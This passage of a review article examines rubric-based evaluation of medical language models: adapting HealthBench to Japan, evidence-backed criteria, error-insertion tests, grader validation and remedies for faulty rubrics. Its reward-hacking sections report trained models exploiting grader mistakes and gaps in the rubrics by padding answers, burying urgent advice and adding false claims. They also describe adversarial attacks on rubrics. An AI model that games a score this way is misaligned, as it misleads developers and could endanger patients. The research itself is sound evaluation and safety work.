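Physicians split bundled criteria, removed duplicates, corrected medical errors and changed weights. Compared with the plain translation, the final version has 18 deletions, 10 additions and 14 new weights. Hisada and colleagues conclude that this kind of editing depends on specialists. They may be right, but their study doesn't show how well the model would have done these tasks, because its instructions prohibited it from changing points or adding, deleting, merging or splitting criteria. It could only flag a case for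 human review.

The model flagged five cases, and in four of them a physician later revised or deleted the criterion. It detected problems visible in the text, such as the unfinished sentence and the reversed sign in the migraine rubric. Only the physicians caught criteria that were clinically redundant or requirements that were too specific.

Five criteria still contained foreign assumptions at the last stage, though all five looked Japanese at first glance. One type of error was naming a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question. A reviewer who checks only whether the wording sounds local would miss this.

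### How stable rankings hide wrong verdicts

To measure the effect of adaptation, Hisada and colleagues had 18 models answer the questions, then graded the answers with both a plain translation of the rubrics and the adapted version. In 44 cases the conversation was the same in both versions, so they could grade the same answers with each rubric.

The verdict changed for 17.7% of the criteria with modified wording. It also changed for 7.3% of the criteria that were identical in both versions, because the automatic grader isn't perfectly consistent. The difference, about 10 percentage points, is a fair estimate of the share of verdicts changed by the new wording. Among criteria that the team adapted specifically to Japan, 25.5% of verdicts changed.

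In one chest-pain case, the original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, and the translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers. It also penalised answers that didn't tell the user to take aspirin. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive. It scored 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the adapted one, although only 4 of the 25 verdicts differed.

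The criterion on calling for help was worth 9 points. None of the 54 answers (three from each model) met the translated version, while 48 met the Japanese one. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but didn't give the emergency number. Most adults in Japan surely know it, so even the adapted criterion may be a little rigid. The researchers chose this case because it illustrates the problem clearly, and most cases changed far less.

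The ranking of models alone would not have revealed these problems. The average score rose by 0.027, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.817, so about 91% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. When no model can meet a criterion, they all lose the same points and their order does not change. Gains and losses on different criteria also partly cancel out within a case.

The gaps between the models' scores changed more than their ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 led Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, by 0.20 on the translated rubrics and by 0.30 on the adapted ones. A hospital choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one would want to know the 0.30 figure. Part of the increase comes from repairs to HealthBench's original faults and from changes to the conversations, so differences in local medical practice don't explain all of it.

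In both this study and the one on bundled criteria, many individual scores changed but the ranking barely did, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that a rubric is sound.

### The dispute over evidence

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, criticise HealthBench for relying on expert opinion rather than the strongest clinical evidence. They warn that this can turn physicians' regional habits and personal preferences into requirements. They consider the risk greatest in low- and middle-income countries, because guidelines there may differ from those the physicians know and HealthBench has few cases on neglected tropical diseases.

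They propose linking each criterion to a particular version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria with better evidence, as rated with GRADE, a standard system for judging how certain medical findings are. They would also let the context override a guideline. Chen, Sun and colleagues, who built the lung cancer rubrics in GAPS from a guideline, similarly complain that rubrics written by hand are subjective.

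*Position* found in August 2026 that guidelines support about 89% of HealthBench Professional's clinical criteria, though it prefers the more cautious figure of 86%, which allows for mistakes by the language model that matched criteria to guidelines. This is the strongest evidence that physicians did not mostly write down personal habits, because the share would surely have been much lower if they had.

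But this doesn't settle the dispute, partly because the critics were writing about the original HealthBench, which has different conversations and over 40 times as many criteria. Also, *Position* shows that someone can find support for most criteria afterwards, whereas Mutisya and colleagues want each criterion's author to record the source in advance, so that a reviewer can see which guideline the criterion follows and replace the criterion when the guideline changes.

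Whether guidelines support a criterion also depends on the country. The Brazilian emergency numbers in the chest-pain case were presumably correct in Brazil, so a search of Brazilian guidance would have supported that criterion. Every good answer for a user in Japan would still have lost marks under it.

*Position* questions the use of guidelines as a standard of truth, since they simplify, go out of date and can't cover every patient. It describes an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen ankles. The swelling was a side effect of the heart drug diltiazem, and she was taking furosemide to reduce it. An AI tool that relies on guidelines recommended more furosemide. Her physician successfully treated her by stopping the diltiazem and reducing the furosemide. A criterion requiring a higher dose of furosemide could have cited a respectable source and still been wrong for her.

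The same paper notes that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time in practice, far below the 86% in the rubrics. It suggests that physicians who write criteria may rely on official documents instead of using their full experience. A simpler explanation is that physicians have time to look things up when they write a rubric. The two figures also measure different things, the care that patients received and the criteria that physicians wrote.

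On balance, the critics are right to ask for sources, but a source can't replace a physician's judgement about the case. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* shows one way to record sources. It accepts evidence only from a controlled collection of about 40,000 documents, ranked in three tiers from highest to lowest: current guidelines and official safety documents, consensus statements from professional bodies, and textbooks and approved hospital procedures. The paper acknowledges that nobody has validated this ranking.

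Recording a source in the warfarin rubric would help most for the 4-gram paracetamol limit, because a national authority could revise it.

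## What incomplete rubrics miss and what models trained on them learn

Recording a source helps a reviewer check a rubric's criteria, but it doesn't reveal an error that no criterion covers. Suppose an answer to the warfarin question meets all four positive criteria, then adds that the user can take 300 mg of codeine if paracetamol isn't enough. A normal dose is 30 to 60 mg, and 300 mg could dangerously slow a 71-year-old's breathing. None of the five criteria mentions codeine, so the answer gets full marks.

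Such a gap makes one answer look safer than it is when the rubric is used in a test, but it can change how a model writes all its answers when the rubric is used in training.

### Errors inserted on purpose

*When Rubrics Fail* measured how often rubrics miss a known error. OpenAI's model o3 answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. For each answer, two other models decided which of 13 kinds of error could apply, and another model inserted one error while leaving the rest unchanged. A program checked the size of the edit, and a language model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect care.

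This produced 1,921 pairs of answers for HealthBench, 1,723 for HealthBench Professional and 2,700 for LiveMedBench. Each benchmark's usual grader then scored both answers in each pair on the same rubric. The model that inserted the errors didn't use the rubric's criteria. In a similar experiment by Chen, Maiga and colleagues, the errors were designed to contradict the rubric, which should make them easier to catch.

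Ties were the most common result on all three tests. The summary measure, paired AUROC, is the share of pairs in which the original answer scores higher, with each tie counting as half. A perfect rubric would get 1, and random guessing would get 0.5. HealthBench did best, with 0.599, so the original answer won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, probably in part because its rubrics average about two criteria each, compared with more than eleven for HealthBench.

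The rubrics were better at catching errors that physicians expect, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait and see. The errors they caught least often included wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target. A long answer can contain a dozen numbers, and a rubric would need a criterion for each. On HealthBench, the original answer outscored the version with an error in most pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. Ties were still the most common result when two other models did the grading.

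Twelve reviewers judged whether the errors in 117 of the HealthBench pairs could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. The reviewers were five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist, and each pair had two reviewers. They said the error could alter diagnosis or management in 80.3% of reviews.

| Inserted error | Reviews saying it could change diagnosis or management |
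|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 100% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% |
| Too little urgency | 100% |
| Drug unsafe for this patient | 94.4% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 94.4% |
| Too much urgency | 72.2% |
| Unjustified confidence | 66.7% |
| Invented evidence | 50.0% |

Each percentage comes from only 18 reviews, and the question sets a fairly low bar because it asks what *could* happen. The reviewers also didn't have to find the change, because their screens highlighted it. Still, they were unanimous about doses and thresholds, so it seems clear that rubrics often miss errors that matter. In one pair, the altered answer suggested aspirin for a child with an ear infection, and both reviewers said yes. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children, a rare but dangerous illness.

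The study shows how little a rubric score may change when models make these errors, but not how often models make them on their own.

### Coverage against specificity

The study gives good evidence that writing more specific criteria helps. In a separate experiment, the researchers used 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers from an existing collection. Success depended heavily on which model did the grading when the rubric was general, but the graders' results were much closer together with specific criteria, because the rubric supplied facts that a weaker grader might not know.

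The researchers then removed the criteria that checked particular facts. On the hardest pairs, AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. On HealthBench, criteria written for one question also did better than shared criteria, scoring 0.61 versus 0.54.

But a specific criterion covers only the fact it names. "Gives a limit of no more than 4 grams in 24 hours" would catch an 8-gram limit for paracetamol, but not the codeine error. "All the doses are safe" would cover both, but the grader would have to supply every safe dose, a fault RIFT calls ungrounded verification. A longer rubric doesn't remove the trade-off either, as the researchers found that adding irrelevant criteria didn't help.

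A compromise rubric had one criterion for each known kind of error. With it, the grader caught 90.6% of invented evidence, 86.4% of cases with too much urgency and 61.8% of treatment errors. However, these criteria gave the grader a strong hint about what to look for. The grader also often marked real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

Another approach is to split each answer into separate claims and search for outside evidence supporting each one, instead of using a rubric. In 380 pairs with tied scores, this flagged the inserted error in about 78% of pairs, including many wrong doses. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified o3's answers, but the rate is too high for automatic penalties. Physicians could still use the flagged claims to decide what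 to check first.

### Reward hacking

When a rubric score is the reward in training, the model tends to learn whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps a patient. If the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, researchers call this reward hacking. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to cheat.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a form of overfitting in which the model adapts too closely to the rubric, which is one imperfect attempt to write down what a good answer contains.

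An answer can score higher than it deserves in two ways. The grader may give credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be poor because the rubric leaves something out. A better grader can fix only the first problem. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate the two.

#### When the grader makes mistakes

Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions with machine-written rubrics. One run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies later regraded the answers but was not used in training.

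With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the grader had newly marked as met. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% at the end, so the model was increasingly learning to exploit the grader's mistakes. With the strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

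HealthBench scores from a separate grader diverged in the same way. The model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

Graders made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted part of a bundled criterion as the whole, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in similar proportions, so clearer criteria should help even a team with a strong grader.

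#### When the rubric leaves something out

The run with the strong grader produced the more worrying result. The panel of three judges compared the original and trained models' answers to 500 medical questions. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

The judges without the rubric also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

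| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved only completeness. This may be because the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what the grader had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria on factual correctness or on things an answer should avoid carried 8.6%.

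The model went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria, where the points were, to meeting 42.5%. The share it met in the other group of criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The longer answers also contained more false claims, mostly, it seems, because they contained more claims overall. Answers that met more presence criteria had more claims, including more false ones, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met (a correlation of −0.008).

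The judges were told to base the factual correctness score on the number of false claims, and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. That seems right for medicine, where one false claim can do harm even among many true ones. But judges with different instructions might have found a smaller drop in factual correctness.

Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't test the explanation directly. They describe their evidence as correlational because they didn't retrain the model on rubrics that give errors more weight. They ran each setting only once, and all the judges were language models.

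The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and the other group 22.5%. The decline was milder, with overall quality falling from 4.64 to 4.41. This doesn't show that a more balanced rubric protects against reward hacking, because the same trained model was answering different questions and HealthBench's rubrics weren't used to train it.

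### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on machine-written medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, then scored its answers on two measures. "Rubric coverage" was the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, so the term here means how much of a rubric an answer satisfies, not how much of a case the rubric addresses. "Appropriateness" was the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which concern matters such as whether an answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

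Training raised rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who published only the coverage score would report an improvement. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model, in about 66% of comparisons for one judge and about 94% for the other.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion required the answer not to bury its advice to seek care in a long text.

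To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and regraded them. Naming a medical item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding a needless high-risk test had almost no effect. A model could therefore gain points by replacing the most important advice with an unexplained medical term. The reward favours naming terms, which is easy for a language model, over harder tasks such as deciding whether a baby needs urgent care.

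#### Making criteria count together

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol. For an urgent case, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k W_k G_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

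Here $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, ignoring signs, and $G_k$ is 1 if the answer satisfies the whole group and 0 if not. An answer satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the error it describes. Each group also has a "failure clause", which describes a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training.

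A model now gains much less by stating an isolated fact. If a group has three criteria and the model meets each of the other two half the time, independently, meeting the third earns the group's points only a quarter of the time.

The researchers compared this with other ways of using the same rubrics:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
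| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall judgement | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The fourth and fifth rows are the best evidence that adding up the criterion scores causes some of the loss in appropriateness, because the wording of the criteria stayed the same. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Asking the grader for one overall judgement of the whole list recovered slightly more, and did about as well as ProRubric while needing much less preparation.

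But well over half the loss remained, so adding up the points can't be the whole explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues' account may explain part of the rest, since no criterion in the original rubrics penalised burying the key advice. Both explanations can be true, because a rubric can leave out important faults and also let points earned elsewhere offset the faults it does include.

ProRubric also adds up the points from different groups, so points earned in one group can still make up for points lost in another. In the ten-criterion warfarin rubric, the answer that called ibuprofen safe scored 0.60 under the usual formula. If the author groups the ibuprofen warning, the paracetamol advice and the negative criterion together, the answer loses all 26 points in that group but keeps the other 34 of the 60, and scores 0.57. If rest and ice are in the same group too, it scores 0.40. How well the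 method works therefore depends on whether the author puts easy points in the same group as the decisions that matter.

Models trained with ProRubric still wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's, and the two judges without a rubric disagreed about which was better. The researchers point out that the untrained model's answers were cautious and missed many requirements, which is a fair defence, but another result in the same paper weakens it. When they trained the model only to imitate the example answers supplied with the rubric data, appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points, but imitation may still be the better place to start for a team with good example answers.

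### Other remedies

#### A bonus for short answers

Baichuan's team noticed that its model tended to "cover everything" when trained on rubrics. *Baichuan-M2* describes a bonus for shorter answers, which the team added to a rubric score between 0 and 1. The bonus is $4/\sqrt{L}$ for an answer of $L$ tokens (words or parts of words), so an answer of 1,600 tokens would get 0.10 and one of 400 tokens would get 0.20. Only answers with good rubric scores qualify, so the model can't get the bonus just by being brief.

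The paper doesn't make clear how good an answer must be to get the bonus. The text refers to the 80th percentile of the scores for one question, but the formula uses the 20th, so anyone copying the method would have to choose between them. Under the 80th, roughly the best fifth of the answers would get the bonus, once that percentile passed a set threshold. Under the 20th, about four fifths would get it, but only when nearly all the answers were already good.

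The evidence is one chart in which answers became shorter while scores on part of HealthBench kept rising. This suggests that the model could cut text without losing points, which is useful for readers, but it doesn't show that the answers improved in ways the rubrics don't measure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a lower length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point. The comparison isn't exact because that was a hard limit and not a bonus, but the result suggests that length is more a symptom than the cause.

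#### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers to a question, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns points only when that criterion is kept.

In one experiment, Qwen3 models were trained with a cheap grader, and a stronger grader scored their answers on HealthBench Hard. When the largest model was trained on all the criteria, its score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% and then declined, averaging 28.2% late in training. With half the criteria dropped, the late average was 30.1%. Dropping half the criteria added 3.0 points for a medium-sized model and nothing for the smallest.

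The peak score was about the same with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slows the decline that follows. A team could get a similar result by stopping training at the peak, but finding the peak requires the stronger grader, which costs about 20 times as much. Dropping 60% of the criteria made results slightly worse, perhaps because the remaining ones covered too little of what matters.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric contains two versions of the ibuprofen warning and the method drops each independently with a probability of one half, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together avoids this problem, and it improved the results further in tests.

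However, dropout can't make up for a missing criterion. An answer would lose no points for the codeine error, whichever criteria were selected from the warfarin rubric. The study's two graders used the same rubrics, so its results mainly concern grader mistakes.

#### Attacking the rubric first

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the gaps before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps for up to seven rounds:

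1. A language model writes an answer that should earn full marks on the current rubric but has a serious defect.
2. The grader checks that the answer does get full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
3. Another model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses points.
4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the defect and keeps the valid criteria.

For the warfarin rubric, the first model might write the answer that suggests 300 mg of codeine. A new criterion could fix the rubric by requiring a safe dose for any other painkiller the answer suggests and listing dose limits for the most likely ones.

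The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one step. When the researchers used the rubrics to train three small models, RubricArmor's gave the best results on 13 of 15 measures. Its rubrics hardly grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average in one set of tests.

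Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out a complete bad answer. A physician reviewing a rubric could likewise try to write a dangerous answer that gets full marks, which may reveal more than rereading the criteria.

Of these remedies, only this one looks directly for missing criteria, but the researchers tested it on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and chat, not medicine. It also relies on a language model to confirm each defect. If that model doesn't flag 300 mg of codeine as dangerous, it will reject the attack and the gap will remain. Physicians could confirm the defects instead for a limited set of seed rubrics, but probably not for tens of thousands of training cases.

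### Would more negative criteria be enough?

If rubrics reward content too much and penalise errors too little, adding negative criteria seems the natural solution, and it would probably help with faults that the rubric's author can predict. Training on rubrics seems to produce a few such faults regularly, including urgent advice buried in a long answer, needless tests and unrequested material. A criterion such as "The advice to seek urgent care comes after several paragraphs of other information" is fairly easy to grade and would fit many cases.

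Mahmoud and colleagues point out that rubric authors can list what an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. An author who adds a negative criterion about codeine still hasn't covered tramadol, a herbal remedy that interacts with warfarin, or advice to skip the next clotting test. In the error-insertion study, the extra criteria likewise helped only with the kinds of error they named.

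Adding more criteria can also make a rubric worse. Nagar and colleagues' physicians rejected many machine-written negative criteria, and training on these might have taught a model to avoid harmless or even useful advice. Yang, Guo and colleagues leave the rubrics unchanged partly because writing negative criteria takes extra work. In a weighted sum, points from easily met criteria could still offset the penalties from added negative ones.

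ProRubric's failure clauses are the closest to a direct test, because they work like negative criteria that an answer can't offset within a group. Before any training, adding a needless test lowered an answer's score by 5.8 points under the complete method, but didn't lower it when points were simply summed. After training, models with the clauses scored only 2.3 points higher on appropriateness than models without them (36.8 against 34.5), which could be chance variation between runs. Language models wrote those clauses, and physicians might write better ones. Mahmoud and colleagues list targeted negative criteria as a future experiment.

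## Checking a rubric before and during use

A team can check a rubric by reading it, scoring a few answers with it, comparing the grader's scores with physicians' scores, and comparing the scores with judgments physicians make without the rubric. Working in that order makes sense because the later checks take more of physicians' time, and a careful reader can find many faults beforehand. Clinical guidelines change, so a rubric that passed every check last year may need checking again.

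### Reading the rubric first

The first check can be done without AI answers. Physicians who did not write the rubric can review it, as two did for each case in the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, and a panel can vote on which criteria are essential. Reviewers are good at finding criteria with the wrong sign, duplicates and misplaced weights, but much less reliable at finding missing criteria.

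A reviewer can also try to write an answer that earns full marks. If no answer can, some criteria probably conflict. HealthBench's sertraline rubric would have failed this check because its criteria on caffeine conflict. If the full-marks answer is long and hard to follow, the rubric probably gives too much credit for minor content.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a more formal check for medical claims. A language model compares each criterion with a controlled collection of documents and labels it "verified", "insufficient evidence" or "applicability mismatch". The model also checks calculations, units and thresholds. Physicians review each finding and resubmit the criterion until they are satisfied.

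A busy reviewer is most likely to need the label "applicability mismatch", which marks a criterion whose source is sound but doesn't apply to the patient. For example, a guideline for healthy adults would be poor support for giving 4 grams of paracetamol a day to someone who weighs 40 kilograms. Checking sources doesn't reveal missing criteria, though.

### The best-against-worst test

A rubric should also give better answers higher scores. Shah and colleagues tested this with their chart-note rubrics for Hyperscribe, software from Canvas Medical. Of their 823 cases, 736 came from real consultations. The other 87 were synthetic, added to cover situations that were rare in the records, such as serious mental illness.

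For a rubric to pass, the lowest of three scores for the note that its author judged best had to exceed the highest of three for the worst:

$$\min_j S_j(\text{best}) > \max_j S_j(\text{worst})$$

where $S_j$ is a note's score in run $j$. Suppose the best note scores 80, 76 and 82, and the worst scores 60, 71 and 78. The best note is well ahead on average, but the rubric fails because 78 is higher than 76.

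Of the 3,060 rubrics that passed (out of 5,797), the study used 1,646, two per case.

A rubric can fail because its criteria don't capture why the author preferred one note, because their wording is too vague for consistent grading, or because the two notes are almost equally good. One clinician described the difficulty of separating the scores as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference". Uniform rubrics should often fail too. The uniform rubric for the warfarin question gave full marks to an answer that recommended ibuprofen and two fifths of the marks to the safer answer.

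A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. With only one pair of notes, a rubric whose scores are unrelated to quality could pass by luck up to half the time. Ranking three notes and requiring the scores to match that order would reduce the chance to at most one in six.

The test also relies on the author's ranking. If the author overlooks a wrong dose in the preferred note, the rubric probably won't cover it either, and the note will still score higher. An incomplete rubric can also pass. A warfarin rubric whose only criterion is the warning against anti-inflammatory tablets would pass whenever the best answer contained the warning and the worst did not. It would make sense for a second physician to choose the two answers, preferably from a set the author hasn't seen.

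Among the rubrics in the study, the median gap between the best and worst notes was 82.9%, but the researchers had already excluded every rubric that failed to separate the two. All the weights were positive, so the study doesn't show how well the test works on rubrics that include penalties.

#### What the rubrics cost

The 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on the work, or just under 18 minutes per accepted rubric. At $100 an hour, each accepted rubric cost about $29.50. These figures assume 3,108 accepted rubrics, slightly more than the 3,060 reported elsewhere in the paper. Counting only the 1,646 rubrics that the study used, the cost was about $56 each.

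OpenAI's model o3 wrote one rubric for each case, at a total cost of about $14, or $0.02 per rubric. The researchers did not run the best-against-worst test on these rubrics. The test would have been cheap and would have shown how often machine-written rubrics reproduce a clinician's preference.

#### How well the rubrics agreed

The researchers compared how the machine-written rubrics and the clinicians' rubrics ranked notes. The table shows the results (median Kendall's tau) beside the figures for two clinicians.

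| Rubrics compared | First four versions | Last three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians' rubrics | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| A clinician's and a machine-written rubric | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

By the end, a machine-written rubric agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other, mostly because agreement between clinicians fell. On average, it dropped by about 0.12, while agreement between machine-written and clinician rubrics rose by about 0.06.

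The clinicians' agreement figure fell as the notes improved. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the later notes scored 100%. Suppose two rubrics differ over one criterion worth 5 points. That criterion can't change the order of two notes that score 50 and 80, but it can reverse the order of two that score 94 and 97. Shah and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the spread of scores alongside any measure of agreement.

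They attribute the rise for machine-written rubrics partly to improvement in those rubrics. But they report generating only 823 rubrics, one per case, so the rubrics seem to have stayed the same throughout while only the notes changed.

Canvas Medical funded the study and employs or contracts four of its authors, and the other five helped evaluate the notes. This is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study, which should be feasible because the team has prepared the data for public release.

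The results may not carry over to health questions. A chart note should record what was said in a consultation, so a language model can build a rubric largely from the transcript. No transcript contains the right reply to the warfarin patient, so the rubric writer has to supply the medical knowledge. On HealthBench, machine-written rubrics did much worse at covering experts' requirements, and even the best procedure missed about half of them.

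### Validating the grader

A sound rubric still produces bad scores if the grader applies it badly. To check the grader, physicians and the grader mark the same answers on the same criteria without seeing each other's verdicts. The simplest measure is the share of verdicts they agree on, but this can be misleading when most verdicts are "met".

Suppose that physicians and a grader each give 100 verdicts:

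| | Physicians: met | Physicians: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 76 | 10 |
| Grader: not met | 4 | 10 |

They agree on 86 verdicts, but a useless grader that marks everything as met would agree on 80. Balanced F1, also called macro-F1, distinguishes a useful grader from this one.

For each kind of verdict, F1 combines the share of the grader's verdicts that were right with the share of the physicians' verdicts that the grader found. The grader marked 14 criteria as not met and was right about 10 (71%), but it found only half of the 20 that physicians marked as not met. This gives an F1 of 0.59 for "not met". The F1 for "met" is 0.92, so the balanced F1, which is the average of the two, is 0.75, compared with 0.44 for the useless grader.

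Kappa corrects for the same problem by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The physicians answer "met" 80% of the time and the grader 86%, so random answers at those rates would agree about 72% of the time. The actual agreement is 86%, which is halfway between 72% and perfect agreement. That gives a kappa of about 0.5, compared with 0 for the useless grader.

#### How good is good enough?

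There is no agreed pass mark for a grader, so most teams compare how well it agrees with physicians to how well physicians agree with each other. *PanCanBench* (2026), a pancreatic cancer test, does this on a small scale, with two oncology fellows grading 424 criteria from 40 questions.

Hisada and colleagues compared nine graders with 997 adjudicated physician judgments. They chose a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, which had a balanced F1 of 0.851 and a kappa of 0.70. Two physicians working separately reached 0.756 and 0.51 on the same measures, so the model appears to grade better than a physician.

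That comparison unfairly favors the model, because it measures the model against an adjudicated answer key and each physician against a single colleague. The two physicians for each case scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same key. Their verdicts helped form the key, which raises their scores, so the model probably grades about as well as a physician.

A grader with a good balanced F1 can still score a single case imprecisely. The chosen grader's case scores differed from the physicians' adjudicated scores by an average of 0.144, where 1 is full marks. That error matters more to someone examining one answer than to a developer who can average over many cases.

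*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* compares its grader with physicians more fairly. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics gave verdicts on 1,296 criteria. The researchers compared the grader with the physicians' majority vote, then compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth physician to settle any split between those two. The grader's balanced F1 was 0.930, and the physicians' average was 0.904.

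Agreement was weakest on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. The grader's kappa on this question was 0.697, and individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. All the answers came from one model, and the check left out the simpler written scenarios, which account for almost half of the benchmark's points. A validation sample should cover each type of case and several models, since a grader may do worse on an unfamiliar style of answer.

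#### Why agreement says nothing about missing criteria

The physicians and the grader work from the same list, so they could agree on every verdict for the warfarin answer with the codeine error. Balanced F1 and kappa would then both be 1, even though the answer is dangerous. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that their validation measures how faithfully the grader applies the written criteria, not whether it would detect an unexpected error.

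*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find omissions when asked if an answer was complete. Across three models and several sets of instructions, the models' ability to separate complete answers from incomplete ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

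When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case about exercise, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the user's abdomen, while the model listed advice on when to seek help and a mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia as missing. Both points may be reasonable, but a table of verdicts would record this case as agreement. Physicians who check a grader should therefore write down what they think is missing, since those notes can become new criteria.

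### When model graders differ from local clinicians

The most discouraging evidence on model graders comes from Rwanda. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used 524 questions from community health workers, with answers from five language models and from local clinicians. Six Rwandan general practitioners rated about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, including accuracy, harm and understanding of the local context. Five language models then rated the same answers.

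A model matched the clinicians on a dimension if its expected score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched them on four of the eleven dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. Combining the models into a weighted "jury" raised the best result to only five dimensions.

None of the models or juries matched the clinicians when scoring answers for demographic bias. The models gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw bias in some of them. A team that relied on model graders would have concluded that the answers had no bias.

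Matching an average is also a fairly easy test, because a model can have the right average and still misjudge individual answers. Average kappa was 0.22 for model-clinician pairs, 0.32 for pairs of clinicians and 0.53 for pairs of models. Agreement between two model graders is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

The clinicians were also biased toward answers written by other clinicians, which they were much more likely to rate highly. The study has no independent standard for deciding who was right when a clinician and a model differed. The clinicians also discussed their ratings with a colleague and settled large differences, so the reference ratings are a consensus among a few doctors from one hospital.

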